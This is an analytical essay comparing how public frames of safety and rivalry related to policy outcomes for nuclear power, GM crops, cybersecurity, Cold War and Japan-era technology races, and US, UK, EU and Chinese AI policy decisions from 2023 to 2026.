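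The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones linked the change in public image to a change in who made the decisions. Their 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, grew out of their 1991 proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, to follow eight issues, including pesticides, tobacco and nuclear power, through the twentieth century. They coded magazine indexes, *The New York Times* and records of Congress, and added stock indices, regulatory data and "reality checks" on the underlying problem. They argued that an industry stays powerful while the public admires its product and friendly institutions oversee it. Critics can break this arrangement by changing the product's image, taking the issue to a different institution, or both.

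Nuclear power fits the argument well. In the 1950s a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated reactors, and a sympathetic joint committee of Congress supervised it. By the early 1970s coverage had turned critical. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977, which gave more influence to other committees that were less attached to the industry. Both nuclear power's image and the institutions governing it had changed before the accident at Three Mile Island, although Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* notes that most pundits dated the country's ambivalence to that accident.

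The economics of nuclear power had also worsened before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975. The oil crisis had slowed the growth in demand for electricity, and high interest rates made any plant that took a decade to build much more expensive. In *Nuclear Power*, Cohen and Lichter attributed the lack of reactor orders since Three Mile Island mainly to activists, worried citizens and the mass media, who they thought had taken over decisions once left to professionals, even though most scientific experts still supported nuclear energy. That may help explain why orders did not recover, but it can't explain why they collapsed four years before the accident.

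The effects of cost and framing are hard to separate, because critics won safety requirements that made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Baumgartner and Jones planned to present their data as simple trends over time, which can't separate the two. Baumgartner's later study of death sentences used a regression to separate framing from other influences. France, a rough comparison, kept building reactors through the 1980s despite the same news about Three Mile Island. It had a state-owned utility and a government that let opponents intervene much less.

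Nuclear power's image later improved again. Ainsworth (2026) describes how a technology associated with catastrophe came to be presented as beneficial and necessary for cutting carbon emissions. But general approval of nuclear power is not enough to get reactors built. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) still listed public opposition among the most prominent obstacles to new plants, along with cost control and the quality of regulation.

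### Genetically modified crops: rules first, alarm later

American officials settled the main policy on biotechnology before most people had heard of the issue. Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002) coded coverage in *The New York Times* and *Newsweek* from 1970 to 1999 and found that it was mostly favorable and emphasized scientific progress and economic prospects. Eyck (2005), in *The Media and Public Opinion*, reports their conclusion that coverage reflected and affected policy decisions.

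Nisbet and Huge (2006) make the order of events clearer in a follow-up study on crops, *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*. They coded 767 articles published in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004. They scored each of nine frames 0 if absent, 1 if present and 2 if it dominated the article, then compared average scores across six stages of policy.

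In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing agencies would regulate genetically modified products much like any others, without new laws for the process that made them. The two newspapers published 26 articles about plant biotechnology that year, and fewer than 20 a year through most of the 1990s. Before 1988 the frame for policy and regulatory detail scored 1.48 and the frame for ethics scored 0.02, so at most two of the 86 articles mentioned ethics.

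Nisbet and Huge argue that this technical framing helped scientists and companies keep decisions inside friendly agencies. But in their data, scientific uncertainty, which they class as a dramatic frame, scored 1.17 in those early years, its highest level in the period. Readers of the few articles that appeared often learned that the risks were unknown, and the permissive rules were still adopted. The small number of articles may have mattered more than how journalists framed them.

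Alarm about genetically modified food spread in 1999 and 2000. People protested, a laboratory study found that pollen from modified corn killed monarch butterflies, and an environmental coalition had taco shells tested and found StarLink, a corn approved only for animal feed. Kraft recalled the shells, other companies recalled millions more boxes, and StarLink's developer faced estimated losses of $100 million. The two newspapers published 155 articles in 2000. But regulation changed only incrementally, and bills to require labels failed every year through 2005. A researcher who looked only at federal rules would find that the alarm had almost no effect and would miss the serious harm to the companies.

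Congress required labels on genetically modified food in 2016, after Vermont passed its own law. The federal law was weaker and overrode Vermont's, so food companies that had long opposed labels had a reason to support it.

Europe took a different course from the United States. A 1990 directive already treated genetic modification as a process that needed special approval. In 1998 the European Union set up a system for labeling and tracing modified products, and approvals of new ones stopped until 2004. Nisbet and Huge attribute the difference largely to European governments giving consumer, labor and environmental groups a role from early on. Other causes are at least as plausible. The British government had admitted in 1996 that mad cow disease could probably infect people, which damaged trust in official assurances about food. European farmers and companies also had less to gain from the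 new crops than American ones.

In the United States and Europe, the earliest rules on biotechnology stayed in place through a great deal of later argument. Frames also varied with how the technology was used. *Mass Media Framing of Biotechnology* (Marks et al., 2007) reports that coverage of biotechnology in farming was positive at first and more negative in the late 1990s, while a smaller number of studies suggested that medical uses received more favorable coverage. The same moral frame could also support either side. Opponents called modified crops an offense against nature, while President George W. Bush told European governments in 2003 that they had a moral duty to accept the crops for the sake of hungry Africans.

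### Cybersecurity: twenty-five years of Pearl Harbor

Warnings about computer attacks come closest to a long-running test of securitization theory, which predicts exceptional measures once an audience accepts that survival is at stake. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, identify three ways of speaking that together set the subject apart:

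- hypersecuritization, in which one attack sets off simultaneous failures in power, finance and defense, on a scale that has never occurred;
- everyday security practice, in which officials connect such disasters with familiar troubles like credit card fraud, and make each computer owner partly responsible for the nation's safety;
- technification, in which speakers present the problem as one for neutral experts, which discourages political argument.

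All three have counterparts in talk about AI. People warn of human extinction, of scams using a relative's cloned voice, and of technical problems that only AI researchers are qualified to judge.

Researchers disagree about whether the cyber warnings worked. Hansen and Nissenbaum call cybersecurity "successfully securitized" and cite new institutions as evidence, starting with the commission on critical infrastructure that President Bill Clinton set up in 1996. Bendrath (2001), in *The Cyberwar Debate*, examines the same commission and calls the American debate a failed securitization. Speakers had used the language of war for years, so he expected a military policy. He found that the policy relied instead on law enforcement, voluntary partnerships with companies, and each agency and company protecting its own networks.

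Bendrath's verdict fits the 1990s better, because a commission and some coordinating offices are ordinary administration rather than exceptional measures. He gives three reasons why the military stayed in the background. First, police and companies described the attacks as crimes or technical faults rather than acts of war. Second, companies owned most of the networks, and only they could install the defenses. Third, the law restricted military action at home, and politicians of both parties were reluctant to regulate the new internet economy.

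Events also weakened the military's case. In February 1998, while American forces were gathering in the Gulf, intruders broke into more than 500 government and private systems. Investigators at first suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and another in Israel. Agencies also reported very different numbers of attacks. For 2000, Air Force investigators counted 14 serious cases in their own service, while the Defense Department reported about 30,000 attacks across all services, a figure that included harmless network signals.

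Estonia had a more serious case in 2007, when attackers disabled the websites of its president, parliament, news media and largest banks. Its defense minister called this a national security situation, and newspapers described it as the first war in cyberspace. NATO sent experts and later backed a cyber defense center in Tallinn, but did not treat the attacks as an armed attack on a member. The attacks had killed no one, and nobody could trace them to the Russian government. Hansen and Nissenbaum consider this outcome a partial success for the Estonian officials.

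Lawson and Middleton's *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019) traces the phrase in its title from 1991 to 2016 and finds that it kept much the same meaning, a catastrophe with physical effects. Government officials were the main people spreading it, often with little evidence, and news media repeated their claims uncritically. Valeriano was still objecting to the phrase after the SolarWinds hack came to light in 2020, arguing that nobody would overlook a real cyber Pearl Harbor.

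A message that stays the same for 25 years can't explain why a policy changes in a particular year. In October 2012 the defense secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor in a widely reported speech. The next month the Senate blocked a bill on security standards for critical infrastructure, which business groups opposed, for the second time that year. President Barack Obama then ordered officials to work with industry on voluntary standards.

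The United States eventually took military measures, and the Pentagon set up Cyber Command in 2009. Trobisch's *Challenges in the Protection of US Critical Infrastructure in the Cyber Realm* describes a debate over using military means to protect networks at home. The most exceptional step was probably Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. No leader had publicly argued for it, so a count of speeches would have missed it.

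Critics nevertheless had reason to worry about the rhetoric. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* argues that constant disaster scenarios encourage policies of control, militarization and centralization. Brito and Watkins (2012) compare the alarm to the inflated claims that preceded the Iraq War. Yet rhetoric alone determines little, since the alarm over Iraq led to an invasion and the alarm over cyberattacks led mostly to partnerships with industry. The clearest harm may have been misplaced attention. Lawson and Middleton report that many people think officials were looking for attacks on power grids when Russia interfered in the 2016 election.

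### Races with the Soviet Union and Japan

Historians have mostly studied the two rivalry cases through archives, speeches and memoirs, so neither has frame counts comparable to those for nuclear power or biotechnology. But the dates are well documented, so researchers can separate plans that existed before the alarm from what happened after it.

| Policy | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
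| Space | The United States announced a satellite program in 1955 | Congress created NASA in 1958 |
| Education | Supporters in Congress had sought federal aid for years | The National Defense Education Act passed in 1958 |
| Missiles | The Atlas missile had been a top priority since the mid-1950s | Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy expanded the missile force |
| Computer chips | Companies had pooled research since 1982, and Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures in 1984 | Companies founded SEMATECH in 1987 with federal money |

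The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year the United States had a new space agency, a new defense research agency and a new education law. The space agency, NASA, took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees. The education law shows the effect of the alarm over Sputnik more clearly. Opponents had long blocked federal aid because they feared federal control of schools and disagreed over segregation and religious schools. Sponsors, who had the idea before Sputnik, put "defense" in the bill's title and emphasized science, mathematics and foreign languages, and the alarm brought them enough votes to pass it.

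John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap", the false claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the United States was ahead. The Kennedy administration still went on to plan a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false claim may have made it harder to stop at fewer, but Eisenhower had started the Minuteman program, and Air Force leaders wanted many more than 1,000. Correcting the claim did not remove officials' other reasons for building missiles.

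In the 1980s Japanese companies took over most of the world market for memory chips, and Intel, which had pioneered them, stopped making them in 1985. A Pentagon advisory panel warned in early 1987 that American weapons would soon depend on foreign chips. Fourteen companies formed SEMATECH that year to improve manufacturing, and Congress provided about $100 million a year through the Defense Department. The Reagan administration generally disapproved of subsidizing particular industries, but the national security argument made an exception easier to defend.

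But American chipmakers really were losing market share to Japan. They had also lobbied hard, and had already won a trade agreement with Japan in 1986. Japan's market share, American alarm and industry lobbying all increased together, so nobody can say how much the framing contributed. It is also uncertain how much SEMATECH helped American companies regain the lead in the 1990s, because they had moved into more profitable microprocessors and South Korean competitors were taking the memory business from Japan.

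### The cases side by side

| Case | How researchers studied framing | Order of events | Policy | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Packages in news; tone of coverage and hearings | Image worsened, then overseers changed, then Three Mile Island | Stricter oversight; no new orders for decades | Interest rates, weak demand, accidents |
| Modified crops, US | Frame scores for 767 articles | Lenient rules came before most coverage | Little change until labels in 2016 | Industry influence, preference for deregulation |
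| Modified crops, Europe | Mostly policy histories | Special rules, then alarm, then a halt to approvals | Labels and strict approval | Mad cow disease, less to gain |
| Cybersecurity, US | Close reading; history of one phrase | Alarm came early and hardly changed | Policing and partnerships, later a military command | Private ownership, legal limits, real attacks |
| Soviet rivalry | Archives and speeches | Plans, then alarm, then money and agencies | NASA, education aid, more missiles | Existing programs, military pressure |
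| Japanese rivalry | Archives and speeches | Lost sales and alarm together | Trade agreement, SEMATECH | Lobbying, market losses |

In the American cases, alarm about a rival most easily led to funding for people who already had a plan. Alarm about a technology more often led to calls for rules that companies did not want, and those calls succeeded when the technology's opponents had somewhere to press their case. Critics of nuclear power could intervene repeatedly because every reactor needed a license, while critics of genetically modified crops had few such opportunities. This pattern is only a hypothesis, since it comes from a handful of cases that are not a random sample.

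### The alarms nobody remembers

People still talk about Sputnik and SEMATECH because the government acted on fears of falling behind other countries. Similar warnings that didn't lead to action are much less familiar. In the 1960s, for example, supporters of an American supersonic airliner warned that the country would fall behind the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, but Congress stopped funding the project in 1971 because of its cost, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere.

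High-definition television is an even better comparison with SEMATECH, because Japan was again the rival and the debate came only two years later. In 1989 an American electronics association asked for $1.35 billion in federal support to keep Japan from dominating the technology. Advocates argued that high-definition television would also determine the future of the chip industry. President George H. W. Bush's White House refused. A researcher who knew only how speakers framed Japan would probably have predicted the same result in both cases.

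Suppose a forecaster remembers 12 alarms about a rival's technology, 10 of which led to a major new program. Alarms then appear to lead to programs 83 percent of the time. If there were also 40 forgotten alarms that led to nothing, the true rate is 10 in 52, or 19 percent. To estimate the real rate, historians would have to list the alarms first, perhaps from the titles of congressional hearings, and then look up what the government did.

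Baumgartner and Jones reduced this problem by studying eight issues over long periods, including the quiet years, but they were still most interested in how powerful industries lose. Nisbet and Huge's study is valuable partly because it follows an alarm that failed to change the rules, even with a food recall, a sympathetic newspaper and an organized campaign behind it.

### How far AI resembles them

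AI has most in common with cybersecurity. In both fields, private companies own the systems and employ most of the experts, so the government needs their cooperation. Officials also disagree about whether to treat the same incident as a crime, a technical fault or an attack by a foreign power. The catastrophes people fear most have never happened, so skeptics call the warnings exaggerated and believers reply that waiting for proof would be reckless.

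The biotechnology case is less likely to repeat itself with AI, which gets far more attention. *The New York Times* alone ran more than 1,900 articles a year mentioning artificial intelligence in the period Schiff studied. Even allowing for passing mentions, that is far more than the 155 articles on plant biotechnology that two newspapers published in its busiest year. Companies and agencies will find it harder to settle the rules for AI unnoticed, though they might still do so for details that few reporters follow.

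Nuclear power shows that a technology's image can turn from progress to danger within a couple of decades. But American AI developers do not need a federal license for each new model, so opponents lack the repeated chances to intervene that licensing gave critics of reactors. Data centers are more like reactors in this respect, since they need land, electricity and local permits. Reactor designs stayed in use for decades, but AI changes so quickly that a rule written for this year's models may be out of date before it takes effect.

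The United States already had one AI race, with Japan in the 1980s. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project early in that decade to build computers that could reason, and in 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began a Strategic Computing program that spent about $1 billion over a decade. Advocates used the Japanese project to argue for the money, although that project was civilian and the Pentagon wanted military systems such as self-driving vehicles. Neither program came close to its most ambitious goals.

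In that race, hardly anyone in government thought American AI was a danger. Cold War officials likewise treated Soviet missiles and the safety of American power plants as largely separate subjects, with different agencies and laws. Today, fears about foreign rivals and fears about the safety of American AI center on the same companies and models.

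## AI policy decisions from 2023 to 2026 set against the frames

Governments made enough decisions about AI between 2023 and 2026 to allow a rough check of how well frames predict policy. For each decision, we can compare what the dominant frame would have led an observer to expect with what the government did, and ask what else influenced the decision. The check is lenient, because anyone who knows the outcome can usually find a frame that fits it. We also have no frame counts for 2025 and 2026, so we have to judge the dominant frame in those years from the speeches and official texts around each decision.

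### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, in a year of extinction warnings and Senate hearings on how to regulate it. The order included testing and reporting duties for developers, as one would expect from the safety frame. But much of this was already under way. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" before ChatGPT appeared, and 15 companies had promised in 2023 to test their models. Congress had passed no law, so an order was the quickest option.

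In the same month, the Biden administration tightened its controls on chip exports to China. It applied the safety frame to American developers and the rivalry frame to Chinese ones.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, along with dozens of Biden's other policies. Three days later he signed his own order to sustain America's "global AI dominance". The rivalry frame fits this well, but so does a simpler explanation, the change of party. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Someone who knew only which party had won the election would have predicted the revocation as well as someone who had coded every speech about China. The alarm over DeepSeek came about a week after the revocation, so it can't have been the cause.

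### A plan named after the race

Trump's January order also called for an action plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, as *Winning the Race*. From that framing, an observer would have expected fewer rules for American companies, faster construction of data centers and tougher controls on China, and the plan proposed all three. It also told agencies to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk, a change that had more to do with domestic politics than with China.

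The plan supported safety more than its title suggests. It called for research on how to interpret and control AI systems, tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. An observer who took talk of an AI race to mean indifference to danger would not have predicted these measures. They may have stayed in the plan because officials could describe them as security measures.

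### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that without this moratorium the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. Republicans held both chambers and the White House, and the frame of rivalry with China had rarely been more prominent. Still, on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

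The Senate's vote to strike the moratorium on state AI laws is the clearest failure of the rivalry frame as a predictor, though the margin exaggerates the failure. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to strike it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed, so not all of the 99 senators who voted to strike it opposed overriding state laws. Republican governors and state attorneys general defended their own powers, parents' groups wanted laws to protect children, and Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. These opponents could accept that there was a race with China and still reject the moratorium.

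Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, describes Republicans offering new preemption language that November. They hoped to add it to the annual defense bill but failed again. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in". It also cites an estimate of $150 million for the lobbying fight over state regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband money. An executive order can't override state laws by itself, so this was weaker than the measure Congress had refused to pass.

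By the following summer, supporters of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, wanted roughly the same thing they had wanted for more than a year, but the justification had moved from beating China toward regulating AI properly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would suspend state laws on model development for three years. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft would also create federal requirements for the most advanced models. Preemption was now part of a bargain over safety. The legal think tank LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

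CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones that resembled companies' existing practices became law. A count of safety talk in state capitols would not have predicted which bills passed, and companies' existing practices would have been a better guide.

### Selling chips to a rival, or refusing to

American officials have used the rivalry frame to justify both selling China the chips that train advanced AI and refusing to sell them. This suggests that the frame does not determine policy, even on chips, where its effect should be clearest.

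| Date | Decision | How supporters related it to rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023 | Biden restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools | China must not use American chips to strengthen its military |
| April 2025 | Trump requires licenses for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden's rules | The H20 could still help China build supercomputers |
| July 2025 | Trump agrees to license H20 sales | Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology |
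| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent | Sales support American jobs and leadership |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies | China must not rent abroad what it can't buy |

Both arguments are coherent. Supporters of restrictions think that China's main shortage is computing power and that every chip sold eases it. Supporters of sales think that a ban gives Huawei a protected market and encourages China to build a complete alternative to American technology. They disagree about how fast Chinese chipmakers can catch up, a factual question that the rivalry frame can't settle.

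Other causes explain the timing better than the frames do. When Trump allowed H20 sales in July 2025, his officials were negotiating with China over rare-earth magnets, and they described the sales as part of that deal. Nvidia had lobbied hard, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met the president. The government then arranged to take a share of the revenue. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November 2026 rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. Officials talked about rivalry with China both when they loosened controls and when they tightened them, so that talk can't explain the change.

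Congress was preparing to go further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defense bill. One of them would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. The H200, which is one generation older, would remain available case by case. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, asked lawmakers to leave such controls out of the bill to help the American chip industry. He, too, presented his position as a way to protect American technology.

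### Britain changes a name, Europe a deadline

On February 14, 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

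The institute kept testing advanced models under its new name, though a critic might have expected it to stop, and it gained a team on criminal misuse. The change did not bring the secrecy or emergency powers that a securitization theorist might have expected. The institute's chair said that it had worked on security from the start. The government also wanted economic growth and good relations with the new American administration, and renaming the institute was an easy way to show both. The number of uses of the word "safety" in British documents would have fallen sharply even though much of the work stayed the same.

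The European Union changed more. Its AI Act was due to impose duties on many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, and postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. European leaders had talked for two years about falling behind the United States and China, so both the rivalry and opportunity frames would have predicted some loosening.

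But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and several governments had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules. Those problems would have created pressure for a delay even if nobody had mentioned a race. The same amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, so a researcher who coded it simply as "deregulation" would miss that legislators tightened one part of the law while loosening another.

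### The argument that race talk drives deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that such decisions belong to a pattern he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Officials and companies describe AI as a contest for supremacy. On this view, anything that slows a country's developers helps its enemies, so governments should remove safeguards. Abiri argues that each government's haste gives the others a reason to hurry, and all of them end up less safe. He quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Vice President Vance's claim in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

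Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, then tests three assumptions behind the sacrifice:

- A lead in AI lasts. He replies that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months.
- Rules slow innovation substantially. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, as he thinks environmental standards did for electric cars.
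- Moving faster makes a country safer. He replies that deregulation helps propagandists and hackers in the near term, puts biological weapons within reach of more people after that, and in the long run leads countries to deploy systems they can't control.

The first reply is weaker than it looks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect AI to take over AI research. After that, a small lead would grow instead of shrinking, and a few months could decide the outcome. Past convergence is little evidence about whether this will happen. But the doctrine also has a weakness, because it assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If that assumption is wrong, safeguards matter even more to the leading country.

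Abiri mainly asks whether deregulation makes countries safer. He also claims that race talk causes deregulation, and the decisions of these years support only part of that claim. Trump's January 2025 order, the House moratorium and the December 2025 order on state laws all fit. The Senate vote doesn't, and neither do export controls, which are regulation that rivalry produced. The Trump administration also moved back toward oversight in 2026, while still talking about winning. It issued an order on AI security, and by August it was showing a few companies the outline of a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before wide release.

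Companies also had reasons unrelated to China for resisting rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Without the rivalry frame, the companies would probably have relied more on arguments about jobs, innovation or the cost of compliance. The frame may still have won them allies who cared little about those things, but showing that would require comparing similar proposals, some whose sponsors mentioned China and some whose sponsors did not.

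### Who made the race?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues that the story of the United States and China racing toward a decisive form of AI is largely an American creation. He says technology companies and national security commentators spread it before there was good evidence that China's government was in such a race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly find that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, but that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, for example, is mostly about getting existing AI into factories, hospitals and public services.

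Rendall and his coauthors worry that the story could come true, because China's leaders will have a reason to race if they conclude that the United States is seeking permanent dominance. They warn that the United States might then lose the race, the two countries might go to war, or both might lose control of the AI they build.

The best reply is that the United States and China really are competing over AI, and the talk reflects it. In 2017 China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, five years before ChatGPT made the subject popular. Both countries' armed forces want AI. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies that now aim for superintelligence, and its chief executive has called human-level AI the company's primary objective. American officials had little need of lobbyists to see that a rival state with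 capable laboratories was worth watching. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks it plausible that a leading country could at some point make its advantage permanent.

This reply rebuts the view that the competition is imaginary, but it is less effective against Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim. A country can compete for markets, scientific prestige and military uses without staking everything on reaching superintelligence first. One company's ambitions are also weak evidence of a government's plans.

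The two sides make different predictions that researchers could test. If race talk reflects real events, it should rise after Chinese advances such as DeepSeek's and fall when the American lead grows. If companies produce it to avoid regulation, it should rise when legislators propose rules, whatever Chinese laboratories are doing. Both explanations could be partly true. Testing them would not determine which policy to adopt, since people who agree that the race is real have drawn opposite conclusions about chips.

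### Coding the policies as well as the words

To forecast policy from frames, researchers need to measure policy as carefully as they measure frames. They have started to build such measures, but the two most relevant ones don't yet record the information most needed here.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score a policy's text on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. (Carvão also led the study of comments on the AI Action Plan.) They interviewed 24 experts and wrote 31 descriptions of provisions a policy might contain, such as testing requirements or export controls. Software divides each policy into overlapping 200-word passages and measures how close in meaning each passage is to each description. The policy's score for a description comes from the closest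 passage, so a short but important clause doesn't get lost in a long bill.

Carvão and colleagues developed the method on 91 policies and checked it on 883 more. The EU's AI Act scored 61 for safety and 53 for national security, while an American defense authorization act scored 53 and 60. The 20 policies they had chosen as models of safety policy averaged slightly higher for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3). They see this as a sign that the two goals overlap, particularly in cybersecurity, but acknowledge that the software may also understate the differences.

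The instrument measures what a policy is about, but its designers say it can't show whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts something. It could therefore give similar scores to a rule that bans chip exports and one that permits them, or to a law that requires safety tests and one that forbids states to require them.

Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, try to measure the direction of policy change. They compare two Chinese policy directives, asking first whether both concern the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continues, expands, restricts or reverses the earlier one. They separate these questions because governments often describe a policy change in the language of another subject. China imposed its Zero-COVID rules as disease control and lifted them in the name of growth and stability. A researcher who compared only the vocabulary might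 conclude that the two directives were unrelated and miss the reversal.

Even two trained coders agreed only moderately on the five possible labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other leading models scored below 0.3 against the expert labels, while a smaller model that the researchers trained on 1,000 expert-labeled pairs reached 0.52. The researchers then applied the smaller model to China's AI policies from 1980 to 2024. For the years under Xi Jinping, it identified 1,147 expansions (about 92 percent of the changes), 86 restrictions and 18 reversals. Chang and colleagues conclude that China has not simply tightened control over AI, contrary to what Western news often suggests.

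That conclusion needs care because an "expansion" in their scheme can mean more money, wider coverage or stricter obligations, so a bigger subsidy for AI companies and a tougher censorship duty would both count. Relaxing a rule counts as a "restriction", even though it would give developers more freedom. The totals therefore show that Chinese officials mostly added to their AI policies, but not whether they were speeding the industry up or holding it back. The model also labels expansions and restrictions much less reliably than reversals.

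For the question of whether frames predict policy, a coder would need to record who gains or loses freedom under each decision, separately from the reason officials gave. Applied to the main cases, that might look like this:

| Decision | Limits on domestic developers | China's access to American chips | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Tighter | No change | Safety, rights, innovation |
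| January 2025 revocation and new order | Looser | No change | Innovation and American dominance |
| Moratorium on state laws (failed) | Looser | No change | Winning the race; avoiding 50 sets of rules |
| H20 and H200 sales | No change | Looser | American technological leadership |
| November 2026 chip rule | Little change | Tighter | Denying computing power to a rival |
| British renaming | No change | No change | Security and growth |
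| EU delay | Later | No change | Competitiveness; unfinished standards |

In the American rows from 2025 on, officials gave nearly the same reasons for decisions that had different effects. In these cases the rivalry frame predicted how officials would justify a decision much better than which way the decision would go. It was somewhat better at predicting which issues they would prioritize than at predicting direction. Anyone who noticed how often officials talked about China would have correctly expected them to spend a lot of time on chips and data centers. To predict the direction of policy, an observer needed to know who held office, what they had promised, which companies stood to gain and what had just gone wrong.

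### Congress in the autumn of 2026

In September the safety frame became unusually strong in Congress. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes alarm about recent cyber incidents and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with Cruz and Thune. Cruz had held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" 16 months earlier. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, and its head of global affairs said it would support global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

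Republican Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack. In mid-September he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. But Congress had little time left before the November elections, and its members were backing several different bills. LaCasse thought the chance of a law before the elections might be remote, and no federal safety law had followed by late November.

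Democrats then won both chambers. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines fear of AI with anger about electricity bills and water, so it is weak evidence of support for safety rules. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, but predicts that the result will matter a great deal for the industry.

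AI quickly became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. In a November 19 letter to the two candidates, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for outside testing of AI models, clear rules on accountability and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He did not mention China, but one of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, did in his answer. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he proposed mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers and stronger export controls.

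Senator Elissa Slotkin went further in December, calling for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and data center construction, along with an end to chip sales to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). The LessWrong survey had classed her as concerned mainly with losing a race to China, so a forecast based on it would have placed her among the senators least likely to ask for a pause. She may have changed her mind, or the survey may have captured only part of her view. Her two demands are compatible for the same reason as the two halves of Amodei's plan.

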